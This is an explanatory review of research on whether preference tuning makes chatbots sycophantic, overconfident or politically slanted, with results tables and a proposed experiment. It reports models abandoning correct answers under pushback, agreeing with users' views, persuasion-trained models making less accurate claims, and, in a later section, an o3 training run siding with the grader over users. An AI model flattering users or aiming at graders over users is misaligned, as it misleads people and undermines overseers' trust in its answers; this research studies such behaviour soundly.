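Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in at least two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. The next is preference tuning, which rewards answers that people like. Many researchers blame preference tuning for sycophancy, because people may like to hear that they are right. Tests of models before and after each stage only partly support that explanation.

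### From a rater's choice to a changed model

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. A program uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number called its reward. Answers that raters tend to choose get higher rewards.
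4. The program adjusts the chatbot so that it gives high-reward answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and raters compare an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. If they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its reward must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only this difference matters, so the correction can have a reward of zero and the agreeing answer a reward of 0.41.

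Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the fourth step does with such a reward. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer *y* would be

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y) \times e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where *β* is how hard the training pushes for reward. In the example, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The result depends heavily on how often the model agreed before tuning.

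| Strength of training (*β*) | Model that agreed 30% of the time | Model that agreed 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 76% | 13% |

Tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, mainly on questions where the model was undecided beforehand. A model that is almost certain the Earth is round rarely agrees with a user who says it is flat, so tuning has little agreement to amplify. By this reasoning, tuning should cause more sycophancy on obscure or divided questions than on famous settled ones, even if the public debates the settled ones angrily.

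Raters can favour agreement most of the time without producing a reward for it. Suppose they compare ten agreeing answers with one correction. They prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The first nine add about 3.6 to the total reward for agreement (9 × 0.405) and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so the average is slightly below zero.

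### How a dispute affects the ratings

Raters often can't check a disputed claim. If one answer puts the civilian deaths in a border town at 40 and another puts them at 300, a rater has no quick way to find out which is right, and may choose the one that sounds more authoritative or has more citations. The reward model then learns to reward those features instead of accuracy.

Raters' own opinions can also give a chatbot a slant, though this wouldn't make it sycophantic. If 60% of raters support legal euthanasia and choose the answers they agree with, the reward model will score supportive answers higher regardless of who is asking. If raters are evenly split, their choices cancel out.

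Preference tuning produces sycophancy only if raters favour the view of the person who wrote the prompt. They might do so to be supportive, even if they disagree. Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that some raters favour that view because they wrote the prompt themselves. Opponents and supporters of euthanasia would then each reward answers that agree with them. The reward model can learn to reward agreement with whichever view the prompt expresses, even though the raters are evenly divided.

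### What raters reward

The best-known evidence that raters favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The study used 23 features to describe pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and a statistical model to test which features predicted the raters' choices. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

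That result doesn't distinguish agreeing with a true belief from agreeing with a false one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values.

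An AI grader scored how far each answer validated the user's claim. The two answers in a pair most often tied. When they differed, people chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the example above, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more validating answer than the less validating one.

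| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, with real evidence or experts on both sides | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or personal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or personal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, raters favoured agreement less on open factual questions than on correct factual claims, where agreeing is right. They favoured it more on contested moral questions than on open factual ones. This fits Nogueira and colleagues' test, in which models sided with users on many value questions but seldom on settled science. The main breakdown leaves out false factual claims, so it doesn't show how raters respond to politicised facts.

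Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally prefer flattery, and that the pressure to agree depends on who rates the answers and the instructions they are given. They also warn that a model rewarded for agreeing with many correct claims may learn to agree with claims in general.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether trained reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with mistakes. They took factual quiz questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user question the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake got the higher average score.

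The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, so optimising for reward should reduce sycophancy on those prompts. The researchers tested this by having a chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This reduced sycophancy on the second group of prompts, as expected, but increased it on the first. The quiz questions were mostly undisputed, so the experiment shows how a bias among raters could spread, but it does not show that controversy makes the bias larger.

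### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference tuning were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested this on three small open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage.

On the factual test, users disputed the model's correct answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is the share of those answers that the model abandoned. On the opinion test, users described themselves and their beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language-technology research. The score is how often the model chose the user's side, so 50% is neutral.

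| Test and model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Facts, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Facts, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

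Overall, training after the base stage made all three models less sycophantic on facts and more sycophantic on opinions. Because the same training can change sycophancy in opposite directions on settled questions and value disputes, an average over both would hide the difference.

Most of the change came before preference tuning. Across nine comparisons, including those from a third test on personal advice, preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference tuning, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify. It isn't obvious why this training would make a model agree with people's politics.

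The researchers also looked for a source of the agreeing answers in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Supervised fine-tuning conversations and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. Many of these datasets involve personas and cheerful words such as "glad", so the measure may partly reflect a friendly tone.

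These results don't rule out an effect from preference tuning. Other AI models that had already gone through preference tuning wrote a sizeable share of the fine-tuning conversations, so a chatbot trained on them could pick up a tuned model's habits before its own preference tuning starts. In the preference data, the chosen answers also activated the agreement direction more than the rejected ones did in all three families, so the pairs pushed weakly towards agreement.

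The three models were also tuned with methods that adjust the chatbot directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues found that a chatbot tuned with a reward model was more sycophantic than the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The effect may depend on the tuning method or on the model. The three open models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots don't release copies from each stage of training.

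### Confidence after tuning

The classic evidence on calibration is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the tuned model's confidence was a much poorer match. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of other later training. Exam questions are also seldom contested, so the result doesn't show whether tuning harms calibration more on disputed facts.

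The formula from Shapira and colleagues suggests how the harm could arise. Suppose a base model gives the figure of 40 deaths a probability of 70% because 70% of its training texts say so. If raters choose 40 over 300 in 60% of comparisons, perhaps only because the figure sounds familiar, training with *β* = 5 would raise the model's probability to 95% without any new evidence about 1944. If majorities in such disputes are right 70% of the time, tuning would have made a well-calibrated model badly overconfident.

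Preference tuning could also teach a model to report the dispute, if raters consistently preferred answers that gave both figures. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most of the tests that developers try to do well on give no credit for admitting doubt, which rewards guessing.

### Political slant and persuasion

A reward model can also favour one side of a dispute regardless of who is asking. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. All the publicly available reward models it tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

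The researchers then trained reward models to favour true statements over false ones, after excluding the explicitly political material they had found in the data. These models also scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models usually leaned further left. This could mean that the left-leaning statements happened to resemble the true ones in content or style. The result doesn't show that a chatbot tuned with such a model would get more facts wrong. A slant could also arise before preference tuning, since Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already had political positions close to those of its training text.

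The clearest evidence that tuning can lower accuracy on political topics comes from training models to persuade, rather than from preference tuning. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training, given to some of the models, increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompts designed to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

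The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information. A model that produces facts and figures as fast as possible may well run out of true ones that support its case. Ordinary preference tuning doesn't reward changing people's minds, so the result shows a possible effect of tuning rather than its usual effect. The experiments covered only political issues, so they can't show whether persuasive models would be just as inaccurate when arguing for one consumer product over another.

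Training can also teach a model to aim at whatever it thinks the grader wants. This is hard to detect because graders and users usually want the same things. A model that starts using a certain style of code after learning that graders like it may simply assume that users like it too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two aims by training models on made-up documents that said the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another.

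In one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later copies of the model sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. On a contested topic, a model with this habit would give the answer it expected a grader to like, even if the user had asked for a frank assessment. If it thought graders liked balance, it might present two sides of a settled question, which a test that rewards balance would score as an improvement.

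### Training for even-handedness

Some developers tune their models specifically for political topics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of character traits, such as answering so that nobody could tell whether it is conservative or liberal. Anthropic also gives Claude standing instructions, known as a system prompt, at the start of each conversation on its website.

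To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model answered both with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
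| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test with about 500 questions, which covered 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's rhetoric, presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. Emotionally charged questions caused the most bias, especially those from the left.

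#### Neutral wording and accurate facts

Neither test scores factual accuracy. A model could write one essay for a tax cut and one against it, invent a statistic in each, and still be perfectly even-handed. Anthropic lists accuracy among its aims for Claude, but the published scores don't measure whether Claude achieves it.

An answer can seem neutral without being useful. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and balanced but didn't do what the user had asked. This caused the largest disagreement between graders over Llama 4.

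Even-handedness is a large part of reliability in value disputes, so these tests measure something that matters. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for legal euthanasia and a few bullet points against it is treating one side unfairly. But even in these disputes, a single request from each side doesn't show whether the model would change its position after five rounds of argument.

Treating both sides equally can make answers about politicised facts worse. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another for evidence that they don't, two equally convincing replies would mislead the first user. Both companies allow for this. Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there is more than one legitimate viewpoint. In practice, though, an AI grader has to decide which questions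 are settled. One of Anthropic's traits for Claude includes the statement "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". That is reasonable for abortion, but a model that applied it to vaccines might correct people too gently.

#### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had already asked models in an earlier version not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda and to be objective by default. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

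Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec drops most of the detailed style guidance but keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This rule addresses the behaviour that Fu and colleagues found when they told models a user's political group.

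Another new part of the Spec tells models to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. The two instructions are compatible, since a model can remember that someone is a nurse without guessing her views on abortion. But it may be hard to train a model to remember such facts without making such guesses. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models more sycophantic when giving personal advice.

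The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. This comes close to describing what can go wrong with preference tuning. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is evidence of what the company is aiming for, not of how reliable its models are.

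### Isolating the effect of preference tuning

Tuned models of the same generation can behave very differently, as Mistral Large 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Nogueira and colleagues' test. Gaps that large are good evidence that developers' choices matter, but the two models also differ in their training text, size, example conversations and any later training with checkable answers, all of which could contribute to the gap or explain it alone.

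Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Part of a model's score may therefore come from its system prompt rather than its training, which further complicates some comparisons.

Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot holds the pretraining text constant but can't separate the effects of the later training stages. The GPT-4 calibration result and Moore and colleagues' comparison of consistency in base and tuned models both have this limitation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* provides better evidence because it compares copies of a model from successive stages, so each copy differs from the next by only one stage.

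Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the reward, using AI judges instead of human raters. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B and told the judge either to emphasise a value, such as empathy or social harmony, or to play it down. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the value had raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 2.95 percentage points. This is direct evidence that changing the reward can cause sycophancy, but the effect was modest even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With values chosen at random, emphasis sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

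A similar experiment could test preference tuning on contested topics. Researchers could make three copies of one open model after supervised fine-tuning on human-written conversations.

- The first gets no preference tuning.
- The second gets the usual pairs of answers.
- The third gets the same number of pairs, balanced so that raters favoured agreement only where the user was right or the choice was a matter of taste.

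Researchers would then ask all three copies of the model the same contested and uncontested questions, matched for difficulty, and measure accuracy, calibration and sycophancy. For value disputes, they would have users on both sides ask each question.

The uncontested questions are essential because preference tuning could make a model worse on all topics, not especially on contested ones. Suppose tuning on the usual pairs raises sycophancy from 20% to 30% on contested facts and from 20% to 28% on uncontested ones. Tuning would have caused a serious problem, but only 2 points of the 10-point increase on contested facts would be related to the topic being contested. None of the tuning experiments above report that difference for matched questions.
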